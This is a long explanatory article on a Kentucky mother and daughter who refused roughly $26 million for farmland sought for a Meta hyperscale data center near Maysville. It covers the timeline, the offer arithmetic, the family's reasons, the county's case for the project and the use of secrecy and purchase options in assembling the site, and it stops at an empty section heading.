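# The Kentucky Family That Refused $26 Million for Data Center Land

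## The farm, the project and the order of events

Ida Huddleston and her daughter Delsia Bare, farmers outside Maysville in Mason County, Kentucky, turned down a combined offer of about $26 million for land that a technology company wanted for a data center. The company approached them in the spring of 2025 without giving its name. Their television interviews became national news in March 2026. In May the county rezoned other people's land for the project, and in October the county's top official identified the company as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Under current plans, construction will start in the summer of 2027.

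Huddleston, who is 82, has lived on the same farmland since she was 16, as Gioino reported in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (2026), a profile for the business magazine Fortune. She and her late husband built a log home there and raised their children. The family owns roughly 1,200 acres, where several generations still live. The offers covered a bit under half of that land, 71 acres owned by Huddleston and 463 by Bare, who is 54.

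Mason County had about 17,120 people at the 2020 census, according to the Ledger Independent, the Maysville newspaper. Maysville, the county seat, is on the Ohio River in the northeast of the state, surrounded by hilly pasture with some crops and woodland. According to the Ledger Independent's *Hyperscale data center zoning map amendment application submitted*, the environmental assessment in the project's rezoning application lists a landfill, a quarry, a wastewater plant, a car-parts factory and a coal-fired power station among the neighbours. The power station is the Hugh L. Spurlock Generating Station, which belongs to East Kentucky Power Cooperative, a utility that supplies 16 local electric cooperatives.

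### What a hyperscale data center is

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the cabling, cooling and backup power that keep them running. The largest are called "hyperscale" data centers. A draft ordinance in Mercer County, elsewhere in Kentucky, defines them as massive facilities for cloud providers, often with thousands of servers. One company usually runs such a site for its own services, and that is the plan in Mason County, where the rezoning application rules out renting space to outside tenants.

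Artificial intelligence has pushed up demand for these sites because AI models need so much computing. Training a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, requires thousands of specialised processors running together for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards requires more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, roughly 4.4% of the country's total. Its scenarios for 2028 range from 325 to 580 terawatt-hours, or from nearly double to more than triple the 2023 figure. EconoTimes' *Kentucky Family Keeps Farmland as Meta Data Center Plan Advances* (2026), which cites these figures, notes that the laboratory attributed much of the rise since 2017 to AI servers.

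Single campuses have become very large too. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Meta said it would expand Hyperion, its site in rural Louisiana, to 5 gigawatts at a cost of more than $50 billion. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The earlier plan was for more than 2 gigawatts.

The six planned buildings would cover less than 5% of the 2,080 acres in the rezoning application. Baxtel's *Mason County Data Center*, a page in an industry directory, lists each building at 718,740 square feet. County officials have described them as single-story, so each would cover about 16.5 acres, and all six about 99 acres. The project also needs room for nine electrical substations, the largest covering 29 acres, as well as fifteen stormwater ponds and more than two miles of earth banks to block noise and views. County rules keep data centers 750 feet from residential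 areas. Because the ground is hilly, the builders would also have to cut and fill it to make level pads. In all, the work would disturb about 1,350 acres.

Roads, pipes and power lines have to run between all these parts, so a developer wants one connected tract. In farm country that means dealing with many owners at once, and Gioino reports that the company approached dozens. Tim Grosser, who refused, told the Ledger Independent that he expected his farm to end up as an island.

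The other requirements are power and cooling. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centers use water to carry that heat away. Owen McNeill, who heads the county government, told the Ledger Independent that the company came largely for the Ohio River and the Spurlock power station. The power station probably matters more, since the plans filed in 2026 are for a sealed cooling system that would consume no water in normal operation. In May 2025 East Kentucky Power reported that an unnamed customer had asked for 2.2 gigawatts by 2028. McGary (2025) connects that request to the Mason County project in *Mason County official says data center could bring 400 jobs averaging $80,000*.

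### Who decides in a Kentucky county

Despite its name, a Kentucky county's fiscal court does not try cases. It is the county's elected governing body, which makes policy and spends money. The judge-executive leads the court and heads the county government. Mason County's judge-executive is McNeill, who had spent decades in economic development, some of that time as the county's development director, before Governor Andy Beshear appointed him in 2021. He won a full term the next year, according to Niemeyer's (2025) Kentucky Lantern report, *Kentucky could be on the eve of a data center boom*.

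The Maysville-Mason County Joint Planning Commission holds the public hearings on zoning and votes before the fiscal court does. The Maysville-Mason County Industrial Development Authority recruits employers, and it worked with McNeill to line up land for the project. Its director, Tyler McHugh, and McNeill have been the project's main public spokesmen. McNeill, who telephoned farmers about selling, also leads the fiscal court, which has the final vote on the project. This partly explains why people in the county have argued about their officials as much as about the company.

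### From the first calls to the naming of Meta

Approaches to landowners had begun by November 2024, when McNeill phoned Grosser, a doctor who raises cattle on 250 acres, and proposed to buy his farm for what he called an industrial development. Grosser told the Ledger Independent that he said no three times. In March 2025 he and his son Andy met McHugh, a state official and a representative of the company. The representative said he was from Chicago but would not say whom he worked for. The Grossers still refused to sell.

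The company contacted Huddleston and Bare in April 2025, according to EconoTimes and Heckman's (2026) Fox News article, *Kentucky family says it turned down $26M from AI giant*. Bare signed a contract to sell but soon withdrew from it.

Most residents had heard only rumours until that summer. At a fiscal court meeting on July 15, 2025, Max Moran, who lives in nearby Germantown, asked the members whether they had signed non-disclosure agreements about a data center. McNeill and two commissioners said they had. A third commissioner, Peggy Frame, said she had not. At another meeting on August 13, McHugh confirmed that he was working with a "Fortune 100" technology company (one of the hundred largest American companies by revenue) on a campus of data center buildings and offices.

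In December 2025 the planning commission held a hearing on the proposal, which at that point could have covered "thousands of acres", according to WEKU's *Northern Kentucky residents raise concerns over a massive, secretive data center proposal* (2025). In late February 2026 the fiscal court adopted a zoning ordinance with the 750-foot setback and a 50-decibel noise limit, according to WEKU's *Mason County officials approve ordinance* (2026). The city of Maysville put the rezoning application online on March 12.

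The family became famous while this was going on. Huddleston and Bare gave interviews to Local 12, a Cincinnati television station, and to LEX 18, a Lexington station, for *Mason County mother, daughter reject millions as data center land dispute continues*. "I'm staying put," Huddleston told LEX 18. Fox News picked up the Local 12 interview on March 24. By then Huddleston had turned the company down several times.

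Snyder (2026) reported in *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction* that the county gave final approval to rezoning 28 properties on Friday, May 22. A residents' group had sued to stop it two months earlier.

The family had already refused the offer when a second round of coverage appeared in August 2026, but many readers got the dates wrong. Gioino's profile, published on August 7, placed the company's approach "last spring", meaning the spring of 2025, though a reader that month would naturally take it to mean a few months before. By then the approach was more than a year old, the interviews were from March, and the county had already rezoned the neighbouring land.

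On October 13, 2026, McNeill announced that the company was Meta (Schramm, 2026, *Meta announced as partner in 2,000-acre controversial Maysville data center*). The same day, the fiscal court unanimously approved three agreements with the company, including a 40-year exemption from local property tax. Beshear said the state would look closely at tax incentives for data centers (Czar, 2026, *Beshear says state will closely review tax incentives for Meta data center*).

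Meta was probably the company that approached Huddleston and Bare in 2025, although EconoTimes notes that the buyer in April of that year remained unidentified even after the announcement. The offers were for land in the same project, and McHugh told the county in August 2025 that he was dealing with a company that would use the site itself. An agent may have made the approach on Meta's behalf, but that would have made little difference to the family.

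The most recent report, *Residents at Meadowland Village face displacement* (Amman, 2026), said on December 3, 2026, that people in a Mason County mobile home park had until January to leave their homes as plans for the project moved forward.

### How large the project is

When officials first discussed the project in public in August 2025, they spoke of an investment of more than $1 billion. By October 2026, the figure was $10 billion for the first phase alone, according to *Meta Data Center Receiving Approximately $50 Million a Year in Tax Breaks* (Bailey, 2026), an analysis for the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group that opposes the tax deal.

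That first phase is a single 396-megawatt data center, according to the county's October 6 summary of the agreements, which EconoTimes cites. (Baxtel rounds the figure to 400.) The deal provides for up to six data centers. If the other five matched the first, the campus would need about 2.4 gigawatts, close to the 2.2 gigawatts that the unnamed customer had requested from East Kentucky Power in May 2025. So the large campus was probably the plan from early on, and the first phase is roughly a sixth of it. It is uncertain whether the rest will be built. Each later building would have its own 40-year tax arrangement, and Baxtel lists expansions as late as 2038.

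Sources differ on the project's acreage. The rezoning application covered 28 parcels and approximately 2,080 acres, about 1.2 miles outside the Maysville city limits, according to the Ledger Independent's *Zoning request made public for hyperscale data center project in Mason County*. The county's October summary describes a 2,900-acre campus, while Schramm's headline that same month still gave 2,000 acres.

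The coverage does not explain the extra 820 acres or so. The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. Swartsell (2026), in *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky*, describes 2,900 acres as the land the company was looking to buy, while 2,080 is the land the county agreed to rezone. Baxtel's page fits this reading, since it describes the 2,080 acres as newly rezoned and elsewhere puts the whole campus at nearly 3,000. If that is right, Meta may be buying several hundred acres still zoned for agriculture. It could leave them as a buffer around the buildings, but to put data centers on them it would need the county to approve another rezoning.

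## What was offered, and the case for refusing it

### The price

The company offered Ida Huddleston $60,000 an acre for her 71 acres, or $4.26 million. It offered her daughter Delsia Bare $48,000 an acre for 463 acres, or $22.22 million. Together the offers came to $26.48 million for 534 acres, an average of about $49,600 an acre. Farmland in Mason County goes for around $6,000 an acre, Gioino reported. At that price, the same land would have brought about $3.2 million, roughly an eighth of what the company offered.

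These figures are the most reliable because LEX 18 gave an acreage and a rate for each owner. Other published versions use a round total or a rough share of the farm and give different results.

| Version | Acres | Price per acre | Total | Multiple of $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huddleston's land | 71 | $60,000 | $4.26 million | 10 |
| Bare's land | 463 | $48,000 | $22.22 million | 8 |
| Both together | 534 | $49,600 | $26.48 million | 8.3 |
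| "Half of 1,200 acres" | 600 | $43,300 | $26 million | 7.2 |
| The Guardian | 650 | $50,800 | $33 million | 8.5 |

Heckman, like many others, wrote that the company wanted about half of the family's 1,200 acres. That is roughly right, but dividing $26 million by 600 acres gives about $43,000 an acre, less than the company offered either woman.

The offer was ten times the local price only for Huddleston's 71 acres. Bare, who owned the other 87% of the land, was offered eight times the local price. Heckman repeats Local 12's claim that the whole offer was ten times the local price, but at that rate all 534 acres would have brought $32 million.

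The Guardian's version is harder to reconcile. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids For Land* quotes its reporter Niamh Rowe, who described two men arriving at Huddleston's door in May with a contract worth more than $33 million for 650 acres. The price per acre is nearly the same as in LEX 18's figures, so the two accounts differ mainly in how much land the company wanted. The extra 116 acres would have cost about $56,000 each, which falls between the two women's rates. An early contract may have included another piece of the family's land, but this is a guess, and the $26.48 million figure has better support.

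The offer was eight times the local price of $6,000 an acre, but that is the price of land for farming, and data center developers buy in a different market. Wendy Reigel, an Indiana activist who helps communities oppose these projects, told Nargi (2026) that $20,000 an acre would be a low bid and $40,000 perhaps a starting point. She had also heard of $90,000. She was making an educated guess, since most of these deals are secret. LEX 18 reported that the Grossers had an offer of $35,000 an acre in March 2025. By these standards, the offer to Huddleston and Bare was good but not extraordinary.

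The offer was also small next to the cost of the project. If the company had paid $49,600 an acre for all 2,080 acres that the county later rezoned, it would have spent about $103 million, or 1% of the $10 billion planned for the first phase. A buyer with that budget can afford far more than a farmer would pay for a connected tract beside a power station. The price reflects what the site was worth to the company, which has little to do with what the land can earn from cattle or hay.

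### The contract that Bare signed

Many retellings say the two women turned the money down on the spot. LEO Weekly, a Louisville newspaper, wrote, "Not hesitated. Not negotiated. Refused." *Kentucky Woman Turns Down $26 Million AI Data Center Cash For Farm*, published by the technology site HotHardware in August 2026, says they refused "without hesitation".

Bare, who signed a contract before backing out, gave People magazine a different account. According to Gioino's summary of the interview, she signed partly out of fear of eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for public use with compensation, and felt pressure from developers who would not identify themselves. EconoTimes reports that she withdrew after her mother said she did not want to leave.

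WCCB Charlotte's *Would you sell the family farm to big tech for $26 million?* also reports that the pair agreed at first, but it lists fear of losing the land among the reasons they changed their minds. Bare's order of events makes more sense, because someone who expects to lose her land anyway has a good reason to sell it for $22 million.

A summer 2025 article in the Courier-Journal, Louisville's daily paper, may describe the family between those two decisions. It reports that 30 farmers and landowners met in a neighbour's garage that July to compare what they knew about the project. Forward Kentucky's *Kentucky county wants residents to sell their land* includes the article's opening. Those present included "the Huddlestons, who reluctantly agreed to sell their land".

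The passage gives no first names, so it is not certain that these were Ida Huddleston and her daughter. The surname, place and date all fit, and "reluctantly" matches what Bare later told People. But several generations of the family live on the 1,200 acres, and another relative could have signed a contract too. The article also says "the Huddlestons" agreed to sell, while Bare has a different surname and spoke of her own signature. It is very likely the same family and probably the same contract. If so, the contract was still in place in July, up to three months after the company's first approach in April, and Bare took longer to change her mind than "briefly" in Gioino's profile implies.

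Neither Gioino nor EconoTimes gives the terms of Bare's contract, so it is unclear how she got out of it. According to News From The States, some of the Grossers' neighbours signed purchase options, in which a buyer pays the owner for the right to buy the land later at a set price. The buyer can walk away, but the owner normally has to wait until the option expires. If Bare signed one, she needed either an escape clause or the company's consent. If she signed an ordinary sale contract, it may have allowed a short period for cancelling, or the company may not yet have signed it.

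It is quite plausible that Bare was free to refuse. She told Local 12 that the company redrew its plan around owners who were willing to sell, so it could do without her land. Suing a farmer for her family farm would also have been odd for a company trying to stay anonymous. Owners who had already signed may have found it harder to back out. Tim Grosser told the Ledger Independent in 2025 that some of them wanted to.

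Huddleston herself may still have refused instantly, as the story has it. In Rowe's article, she tells the company's men that they do not have enough to buy her out. But her land accounted for only 16% of the money, and the owner of the land that accounted for the other 84% had agreed, for a while, to sell it.

This makes the story less tidy, but it also makes Bare's refusal more impressive. People can turn down an offer by reflex, but Bare had $22 million under contract and time to think about it before she gave it up. Her experience also suggests that, for the neighbours who did sell, signing one of these contracts is weak evidence that they wanted to leave.

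Bare explained her motives only after she had become a well-known opponent of the project, and people tend to remember their motives as better than they were. If the Courier-Journal's "reluctantly" refers to her, it is good evidence in her favour, because it appeared eight months before the national coverage.

### The family's reasons

Both women have talked about the land, the buyer and the likely damage, and reporters have sometimes mixed them up. The Blaze's *Mother-daughter farmers reject eye-popping Big Tech bids* (2026), for example, credits Huddleston with a remark about jobs that Bare made to LEX 18.

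The family talks most about how long it has been there. It says it has held the land since the 1860s, according to The Blaze. Bare told Local 12 that her grandfather and great-grandfather lived and paid taxes on the land, and that the family raised wheat there through the Depression. Huddleston has spent 66 years on the farm, most of them with her late husband. "Money couldn't move what all I've got put in place here," she told People.

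Bare also sees the land as protection. She compared herself to Scarlett O'Hara, who, in *Gone with the Wind*, holds on to her family's plantation through war and poverty. "There's nothing that can destroy me if I've got this land," she said, as long as it kept feeding her. Her reasoning is practical, since a farm that houses and feeds its owners will keep doing so if they lose their savings. A very large sum of money has to be managed, and Bare told *People* that more money brings more problems.

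Bare also said she wanted to "stay and hold and feed a nation", and her mother said that "you can't get food out of a data center". The stronger argument here is that the land would probably be lost to farming for good, since 534 acres in Kentucky make no noticeable difference to the national food supply. A field sold to another farmer usually stays a field, but once a developer has levelled the hills and put up buildings and substations, nobody is likely to farm that ground again. The owner who gets the developer's offer may therefore be the last person who can keep it as farmland, and someone who cares about that will weigh such a sale differently from an ordinary one.

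The buyer's secrecy also mattered a great deal. Rowe reported that Huddleston could learn more about the project only by signing a non-disclosure agreement. Huddleston called the company's approach "mind harassment" rather than a business deal. Bare told LEX 18 that the buyer's identity was a major factor in deciding what to do with the rest of her life, whether she stayed or left.

The family had good reason to want the buyer's name. They would have kept about 666 acres, with relatives living on them, next to whatever the company built, so they needed to know what it was like as a neighbour as well as whether it would pay. Without a name, they could not look up its record in other towns or ask the people who lived beside its other sites. The county did not name Meta until about 18 months after the first approach.

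Neither woman believed officials' claims about the economic benefits. McHugh had spoken of 400 permanent jobs and more than 1,500 in construction. Bare guessed there would be no more than 50 permanent jobs, and that even those people would not work at the site. Huddleston said that anyone promising growth was a liar and that the whole thing was "a scam". The money was probably real, since the company later assembled a site from other owners and one of the richest companies in the world turned out to be behind the project. Huddleston's accusation makes more sense as a claim that the county would not get what officials had promised.

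They also feared for the water and soil. Both cited reports of water shortages and contaminated groundwater near data centers elsewhere in the country, and Huddleston told People magazine that whatever came out of the place would be poison. The sealed cooling system in the 2026 plans addresses their worry about shortages more directly than the one about contamination.

Huddleston also told LEX 18 that she felt sorry for everybody around her. A farmer who sells to a developer gets the whole price, while the neighbours get the noise and construction traffic and may get no money. A higher offer does not help them, because the extra money also goes to the seller, so someone who objects to harming her neighbours for money has no reason to accept it.

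Some of these reasons are stronger than others now that the project is going ahead on other people's land. Huddleston can keep her home and the family can keep its fields by not selling. But refusing protects the groundwater and the neighbours' quiet only if it stops the project, and so far it has just moved the site. Still, a person can decline to take part in something she thinks is harmful even when she expects it to happen without her.

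### What a market price leaves out

By refusing, the family gave up about $23 million, the difference between the company's offer and what another farmer would pay for the land. A market price does not measure how much a farm is worth to someone who does not want to sell it, so the size of that difference does not show that the family made a mistake.

The $6,000 figure is a price for farms that come up for sale. Suppose ten neighbours own similar farms, and the lowest price each would accept ranges from $5,000 an acre for the owner most eager to leave to $100,000 for the most attached. If farmers will pay $6,000 an acre for land, they can buy only from the owners at the bottom of that range. The local price will then be $6,000 an acre, and the most attached owners will not have influenced it.

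Economists call the lowest price an owner would accept her reservation price. If an owner could sell for $6,000 an acre and chooses not to, her reservation price is above $6,000, but ordinary sales cannot show how far above. Huddleston's refusal of a much larger offer suggests that her reservation price was above $60,000 an acre, and Bare's eventual decision suggests that hers was above $48,000.

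Perhaps neither woman would sell at any price. According to Rowe, one of Huddleston's neighbours refused even after being invited to name any figure. This need not be irrational, since money is useful for what it can buy, and an 82-year-old woman who likes her life may not want anything that $4 million could add to it. Her refusal can be reasonable even though she could probably never have paid $4 million for the farm, because her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can turn down.

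A Pennsylvania farmer's choice gives a clearer idea of how much money an owner might forgo to keep land as farmland. Fortune (2026) reported that developers offered 86-year-old Mervin Raudabaugh $60,000 an acre for 261 acres, or about $15.7 million. He instead sold the development rights to a preservation trust for less than $2 million, giving up the right to build on the land so that it would stay farmland.

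He still had the farms, so his sacrifice was somewhat smaller than the $13.7 million gap between the two sums, though still very large. Raudabaugh was willing to take money for his land, but not from people who wanted to build over it. He told a local television station that he did not want to see his two farms destroyed. At 86 he was mostly protecting something he would not be around to enjoy, so considering only what the money could do for him would leave out most of what he cared about.

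The evidence suggests that both women wanted to stay and were not holding out for a higher price. Some owners surely do hold out, and they would talk in exactly the same way, so a developer who needs one last parcel has a hard time telling them apart from people who really want to stay. But Bare gave up a deal she had already signed, and both women went on refusing in public after the company had begun to plan around them, when their bargaining position was getting worse.

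A more serious objection is that the family could have bought a bigger farm elsewhere. At $6,000 an acre, $26.48 million before tax would buy about 4,400 acres, more than eight times what they would have sold and nearly four times everything the family owns. They could also have replaced the 534 acres and kept about $23 million. If what they valued was farming, this argument goes, selling would have let them do much more of it.

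This argument is right about the family's income but less convincing about food. Buying another farm only changes who owns it, and the 534 acres in Mason County would still have become a data center campus. A family that wants to harvest more wheat should take the money, but the exchange does nothing to preserve the country's farmland unless the family buys land that a developer would otherwise have taken.

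The objection fails completely for Huddleston's home. She can buy a better house in another county, but not the one she and her husband built. At 82, she does not have time to form that kind of attachment to another place. The family would also struggle to find 534 acres for sale near the relatives on its remaining land, especially with a company buying thousands of acres around them.

Bare is a harder case. She is 54, young enough to start again, and good land elsewhere could give her some of what she says she gets from her own, such as food and security. If she had been deciding only for herself, the larger farm would have been a strong argument for selling. But if she had sold her 463 acres while her mother kept the other 71, Huddleston would probably have spent her last years next to a data center on land that had belonged to her daughter. Bare backed out when her mother said she did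 not want to leave, and a farm in another county would not have solved that problem.

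## The case for selling and for building

Enough of the family's neighbours agreed to sell that the company could do without the Huddleston land. County officials had encouraged them to sell, and their case for selling is mostly about Mason County's future.

### What officials hope to gain

Owen McNeill, the judge-executive, told Niemeyer he hoped a data center could reverse the county's population decline by providing well-paid jobs, as the Browning Manufacturing plant in Maysville did for families in the 20th century. In an open letter in the Ledger Independent, he wrote that he wanted residents' children and grandchildren to be able to "live, work and play in Mason County".

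This is a serious argument, because farming alone does not keep many people in a county like this one. Even the Grossers, who refused to sell, do not have to live off their roughly 40 cattle, since Tim is a doctor and his son Andy is an engineer at the nearby Mitsubishi Electric factory.

The 400 jobs that Tyler McHugh, the development director, described would pay an average of $80,000 a year, McGary reported. Officials said base pay would be nearly double the county's norm. The jobs would include engineers, technicians, security guards and kitchen staff, and McHugh told the fiscal court that the company intended to hire mostly from Mason County.

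If all 400 jobs appeared, the payroll would be $32 million a year. The Bullvine, a dairy trade magazine, estimates that mixed crop and forage land nets roughly $150 to $400 an acre, so all 2,080 rezoned acres would earn at most about $830,000 if farmed. Even 50 jobs, the most that Bare expects, would pay $4 million, nearly five times as much. Some of those wages would go to people who live outside the county, and the farm figure leaves out what farmers spend locally on feed and repairs. Still, a data center could support more people than pasture does even if officials have badly misjudged the number of jobs.

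Officials also expect the company to pay for things the county struggles to afford. McNeill told the Ledger Independent that the company would cover new water lines and treatment works and was committed to improving schools and roads. At the rezoning hearings in March 2026, Tanner Nichols, the lawyer who presented the application, cited up to $40 million for water and wastewater, $15 million for roads and $500 million for electrical infrastructure, according to the Ledger Independent's *JPC fails to make rezoning recommendation for data center project*. The electrical work would presumably serve mainly the data center. The water and road money comes to $55 million, or about $3,200 per resident, if the company spends all of it and residents can use what it builds.

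McHugh also said in August 2025 that the company could become the county's largest taxpayer. Fourteen months later, the county approved a 40-year exemption that Bailey values at about $50 million a year.

The officials believe that counties have to compete for whatever industry is growing. McNeill said that data centers are now what aluminum plants, steel mills and car factories once were, and that Mason County had beaten hundreds of other sites in three countries. Rick Ross, the county's schools superintendent, recalled in the Ledger Independent's *A statement on the proposed data center* that McHugh had said Maysville should put up a "closed for business" sign if it rejected the project. Ross, writing in a personal capacity, called this a scare tactic.

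Ross has a point. McNeill's own letter cites investments by Pepsi, Stober and Mitsubishi, the last worth almost $1 billion, so the county could already attract employers without a data center. But the county has lost people for years and has reason to want more investment, and McNeill may be right that no other company was about to offer as much.

### Why officials trusted the buyer

Residents had to judge the project without knowing whose it was. McHugh tried to reassure them by saying that the buyer was an "end user", a company that plans to run its own servers on the site. A speculative developer, by contrast, builds a data center and then looks for a company to occupy it. McHugh told the fiscal court that speculative developers build more cheaply and cause many of the "evils of data centers" people hear about, the Ledger Independent reported. An end user has more reason to build well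 and is less likely to leave the county with an empty building. McNeill compared speculative developers to "buy here, pay here" car dealers and end users to Ford.

McHugh was right that Meta would be an end user, but that is more reassuring about the company's finances than about its effect on the neighbours. In August 2025 Max Moran, president of the residents' group We Are Mason County, cited a New York Times report about a home whose well had run dry near a data center Meta had built in Georgia.

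McHugh also visited one of the company's existing sites. He asked at restaurants, hotels and a fuel station within half a mile, and none reported problems with noise or water. He heard no operational noise from within 100 feet of the wall. His visit is some evidence, but those businesses may well get customers from the data center, and a single visit could easily miss its loudest days.

A Meta data center has operated in Gallatin, Tennessee, for two years. The mayor says the center is the city's largest taxpayer and has given generously to local causes (Autry, 2026, *One TN Community Offers A Glimpse At What To Expect*). Residents still worry about utilities, the environment and property values.

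Local officials, rather than Meta, have made most of the public case in Mason County, but the company's plans for a similar project in Indiana give some idea of what it offers. When it broke ground on a campus in Lebanon, Indiana, in February, Meta (2026) promised more than 4,000 construction jobs and 300 operational jobs at a 1-gigawatt site costing over $10 billion, along with workforce training, community grants and environmental projects. The grants fit McHugh's 2025 description of a company that gives money to schools and charities every year wherever it operates, though Meta's promises to Indiana do not bind it in Kentucky.

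### The owners who agreed to sell

Few sellers have explained their reasons in public. Dusty Porter, who owns property on the site, spoke in favour of the project at a public hearing in March 2026. According to WEKU (2026), he argued that other companies would now consider Mason County too. He said the resulting growth might not come in time for his own generation, but "certainly for our kids', our grandkids' and great-grandkids' futures".

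Porter was talking about the county's prospects rather than his own finances. Most residents at the hearing opposed the project. That opposition and non-disclosure agreements may be among the reasons other sellers have kept quiet.

The personal reasons for selling are easier to find in the farm press. The Bullvine used the Huddleston offer to help readers decide what they would do in the same position. It suggests a full sale makes sense for owners whose children do not want to farm, who already expect to stop farming within ten years, and whose offer exceeds what another 20 or 30 years on the land would earn. The money can clear debts, pay for retirement and help children buy houses or start businesses.

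Money is also much easier to divide than a farm. If one child wants to farm and the others want their share in cash, the one who farms has to buy out the rest. The Bullvine warns that the prices developers pay nearby can push the cost of that buyout far above what the land will earn as a farm. A parent who sells avoids this problem. Some of the Mason County sellers probably had reasons like these, though Porter did not mention any such reasons at the hearing.

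### What the money would earn

The Bullvine calculates that $26.5 million invested at 5% would bring in about $1.3 million a year, while farming the 534 acres would bring in $134,000 to $214,000, based on a net income of $250 to $400 an acre. Those per-acre figures are from the upper part of its own range, so the comparison is fairly generous to farming. But the comparison ignores tax on the sale.

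Capital gains tax applies to the difference between the sale price and what the owner paid for the land or, for inherited land, usually its value at the time of the inheritance. The top federal rate is 20%, and state tax and a federal surcharge can add several points. If taxes took roughly 25% of the whole price, the family would keep about $19.9 million.

It is fairer to compare investment income with rent than with farm profit, because a farmer has to work for the profit. The table assumes a rent of $150 an acre, which is plausible for Kentucky cropland but high for hilly pasture.

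| Use of the 534 acres | Yearly income |
|---|---|
| Sell, invest $26.5 million at 5%, ignoring tax on the sale | $1,324,000 |
| Sell, invest $19.9 million at 5% | $993,000 |
| Sell, invest $19.9 million, spend 3% a year | $596,000 |
| Keep and farm, at $250 to $400 an acre | $134,000 to $214,000 |
| Keep and rent out, at $150 an acre | $80,000 |

The 3% row is probably the best guide to what the family could have spent. Rents tend to rise with inflation, while a fund that pays out all its earnings slowly loses buying power, so a careful owner would reinvest part of the return. At 3%, the family would still have had more than seven times the rent. The money would have to earn only about 1.1% a year to match the best farm income in the table.

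The offer also raised the cost of keeping the land. At the local price of $6,000 an acre, a rent of $150 is a return of 2.5%, which is low but not absurd for a safe asset that may rise in value. At the offered price of $49,600 an acre, the same rent is a return of 0.3%.

Most sellers had less land than Bare, and for them the money may have mattered more. An owner with 100 acres who accepted $35,000 an acre, the price the Grossers refused, would have about $2.6 million after the same allowance for tax. Spending 3% of that a year would give her $79,000 instead of $15,000 in rent. Huddleston might have struggled to find a use for her millions, but a farmer in her sixties with debts and no successor could use this money to retire. Timing mattered too. Grosser says the first offer he heard, in November 2024, was $15,000 an acre, which would leave the same owner less than half as much to live on.

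### Who should decide

The right that allowed Huddleston to refuse also allows her neighbours to sell. If every owner in the area had to agree, one household could stop dozens of others from selling and decide the matter for a county of 17,000 people. Nichols argued more broadly at the hearing that "zoning and local regulations aren't designed to stop development," according to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station.

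This is a good argument against giving any one owner a veto, but Huddleston and Bare never had one. The dispute was over whether the county should rezone the land of those who did sell, and the sellers' property rights are a weaker argument for rezoning than they seem. The owners could already sell their farms as farms, but to sell them for a data center at several times the price, they needed the county to change what a buyer could do with the land. Much of the extra money therefore depended on a public decision, so their neighbours have a fair claim to a say in it.

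The neighbours' main complaint is that they will bear the effects of the project without being paid. Jennifer Setty-Botkin, who lives in the Highland Heights subdivision beside the site, told the fiscal court in August 2025 that she feared the project would make the neighbourhood noisier and raise her electricity bills. She said tax revenue was great, but that it should not come before residents' lives and happiness.

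Residents of Meadowland Village, a mobile home park they must leave by January, have the strongest complaint. Greg Jones, a pastor, bought his home there seven years ago, but a landlord controls the land under it. LEX 18's *Meadowland Village residents have 3 months to move* reported that residents received a letter saying the park was under contract to a potential buyer. The developer offered each of them up to $20,000 in approved moving expenses, the same amount it offered Huddleston for a third of an acre. LEX 18 asked Porter and DPD Property Management, the company on whose behalf the landlord wrote, for comment but had not heard back from either.

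The $20,000 may not cover a move. Roger Purcell, a resident with kidney disease who has a ramp at his home, said other parks nearby could not take even half of the homes. Outside a park, county rules require five acres for a mobile home on agricultural land, or one to two acres on land zoned rural residential. At $6,000 an acre, five acres would cost $30,000, not including water, electricity or sewage. The park's owner is free to sell, but the residents have no say in the sale and get a very small share of the money.

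This is an argument for paying the neighbours properly, and it does not necessarily rule out building. If the project is worth as much as its supporters believe, it can cover compensation for the people it harms. Ross wrote that the developers had assured him they would buy out residents worried about living next to the site, and that he hoped they meant it. A buyout would not help people who, like Huddleston, want to stay. But buying 100 homes at, say, $250,000 each would cost $25 million, slightly less than the company offered Huddleston and Bare for land it turned out not to need.

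## Secrecy, purchase options and the fear of eminent domain

Tyler McHugh told NBC News that twenty Mason County landowners received offers and eighteen of them signed contracts to sell if the project went ahead (Kainz, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, 2025). The buyer was anonymous, and at least one owner signed partly because she feared the government could take her land anyway, so the number of signatures is not strong evidence that the deal was fair.

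### How a buyer puts a large site together

A company that wants thousands of connected acres usually hides its identity at first. Quartz (2026) reports that the standard method is to set up a shell company with an unfamiliar name, negotiate through go-betweens, and secure purchase options on the land before any public review. In Mason County, public officials did much of this work. Owen McNeill personally made the first calls to Tim Grosser, and the industrial development authority administered the contracts.

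Buyers hide their identities mainly to keep prices down. Once a seller knows who the buyer is, "the price goes up exponentially", a data center executive at Visa told a conference covered in Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Quartz reports that in the 1960s, Walt Disney's company used dummy corporations to buy 27,443 acres in Florida from 51 owners, at an average of $182 an acre. Land prices in the area rose more than 1,000% once people learned that Disney was the buyer.

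Economists call the underlying difficulty the holdout problem. Suppose a company needs 20 farms for a site that is worth $100 million complete and nothing if any farm is missing. It buys 19 for $2 million each, or $38 million. The last owner can now ask for almost $100 million. Ignoring resale value, the company can't recover its $38 million either way, so paying her is still better than giving up. If the other owners had foreseen this, each would have tried to sell last, and the company might never have started buying.

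Purchase options weaken the last owner's position. A company with options on 19 farms has paid only small fees and still has its $38 million, so it would pay the last owner at most $62 million and could drop the project at little cost. The options also fix the early sellers' prices before the news gets out. Those owners cannot sell to anyone else and may not know for years whether they will have to move.

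The company can also redraw the site to leave out a farm whose owner won't sell. If doing so would add $3 million to the cost of roads and cables, the company has no reason to pay much more than $3 million above the farm's ordinary value. The easier her land is to avoid, the less bargaining power the owner has, and she may not learn that she has lost it until she sees the new map.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because without it a single owner could take most of the gains or block a sale that all her neighbours wanted. But secrecy also hurts owners who don't plan to hold out and only want to know what their land is worth.

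### The Grossers' negotiations

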